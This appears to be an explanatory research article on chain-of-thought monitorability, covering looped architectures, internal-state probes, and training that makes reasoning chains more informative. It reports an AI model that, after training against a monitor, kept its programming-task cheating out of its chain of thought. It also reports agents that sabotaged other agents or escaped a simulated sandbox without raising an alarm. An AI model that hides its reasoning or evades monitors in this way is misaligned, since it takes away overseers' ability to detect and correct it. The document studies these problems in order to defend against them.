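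None of these measurements tests for hubs. A time horizon combines arithmetic, puzzles, factual recall and other tasks in a single number, and competition mathematics depends little on how well a model represents particular entities such as John Lennon. To connect the trend to hubs, researchers would need to measure silent inference through familiar and unfamiliar bridges in successive models, then swap the representations of those bridges to check that the models use them. If hubs drive the trend, inference through familiar bridges should improve first.

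### How much Astra's loops contribute

Astra's reported looped design, also called recurrent depth, has led to a dispute about why the model needs to write so little. According to Fortune, looping saves computing power but keeps part of the reasoning from appearing in natural language.

Before the system card came out, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He thought the reported amount of looping was probably limited, but worried more that developers would extend it until models reasoned almost entirely in their internal states. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Korbak, by then also at OpenAI, attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

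*Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes these exchanges, accepts that the amount of looping is small but doubts that general progress explains the rest. Its author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general abilities and considers the gap between that and 30 minutes unexplained, though contamination might account for some of it. The author adds that OpenAI's explanation, if correct, would be worse news than looping, because a company can remove loops from its next model but is unlikely to stop making models more capable.

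A factor of two in depth doesn't settle the question, because looping can also make stored facts available for later lookups, as it did in the small networks. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain, which also makes it harder to rule the architecture out, though this doesn't show how much looping contributed to Astra. The decline in Gemini 4 Argon, however, suggests a more general cause, unless Google uses a similar design. The cleanest test would be to train two models that are identical except that only one has loops, and compare their time horizons, but outsiders can't do this with a model of Astra's size.

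### Reading internal states and actions

A step that a model doesn't write down may still be readable inside the network, and hubs could make it easier to detect. If every cue for Lennon leads to the same internal pattern, a probe trained on questions about "Imagine" should also detect him in a question about Paul McCartney's songwriting partner. Without a hub, a monitor might need a different probe for each kind of question. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that have direct access to a network's internal states as well as its chain of thought.

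In experiments on two-hop questions, researchers could read the correct bridge from small networks that were not yet using it, but failed to find a bridge in other networks that clearly generalised. A monitor that reads internal states could therefore flag ideas that play no part in what the model does, and miss ideas that do.

A monitor can also watch what agents do, even if they write nothing about it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many harmful acts, such as sending private data to a stranger, are visible whatever the agent was thinking.

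But monitors catch much less sabotage when they can read only an agent's actions and not its reasoning. In two of the time-horizon study's tests, the model acted as the monitor and tried to detect sabotage by other agents. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of innocent cases, Astra caught 99 percent of the sabotage when it could read both the chain of thought and the actions, and 54 percent with the actions alone. GPT-5.5 caught 99 and 56 percent. Astra's greater ability did not make up for the missing chain of thought, perhaps because the same action can be part of an honest plan or a dishonest one.

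### Training models to write more informative chains

Developers could also train models to write more of their reasoning in their chains of thought. They could reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly, but this may teach the model to satisfy that monitor. Anwar and colleagues instead reward a chain for making the model's output easier to predict, without a monitor or any labels for bad behaviour.

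For each prompt *x*, the model produces several chains, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain *i* and its output *o*ᵢ is

*r*ᵢ = (1/length of *o*ᵢ) × [ln *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln((1/*n*) Σ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

The first term in the brackets measures how likely the output is after its own chain, and the second measures how likely it is on average after all the chains. Suppose there are two chains, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the expression in brackets is ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the output were equally likely after both, the reward would be zero. On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between chain and output, which is how much the chain reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals.

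A model could cheat by giving its reasoning chains a private meaning. To discourage this, the training penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain. It also focuses on the least informative chains, because a high average could hide the cases that most need monitoring.

The method restored part of the monitorability lost in training for short answers. On the difficult science questions, it recovered 56 percent of the loss while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. The researchers also tested it on a model that cheated on programming tasks and, after training against a monitor, usually kept the cheating out of its chain of thought. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding the model just for writing more, until its chains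 were about as long, raised detection to only 3.9 percent. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

The formula also shows why this method may not restore the steps that hubs make unnecessary. If a model will certainly answer "Yoko Ono" whatever it has written, that output has a probability of 1 after every chain, so the reward is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0 whether or not the chain mentions Lennon. The reward can help only when different chains lead to different outputs. That is more likely in a long programming task than in a question with one short answer, so the limitation may matter less for agents than for two-hop questions.

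In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar and colleagues showed that a chain of thought must share information with the output for monitoring to work, but that monitoring can still fail if the monitor can't extract that information.

### Testing monitors on whole tasks

Balesni and colleagues advise researchers to test monitoring on complete agent tasks rather than infer how well it works from two-hop questions. An agent writes thousands of tokens, receives new information from its tools and can correct its mistakes. A model might therefore do much of an agent's work silently even if it can't find the birthplace of Russ's spouse. If it can find the birthplace, it might still have to write out any plan long enough to be dangerous.

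AISI could not finish such tests on Astra before the model's release. Its December report describes one on other models, in which agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. It refused the task in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every case where escaping required the most complicated actions.
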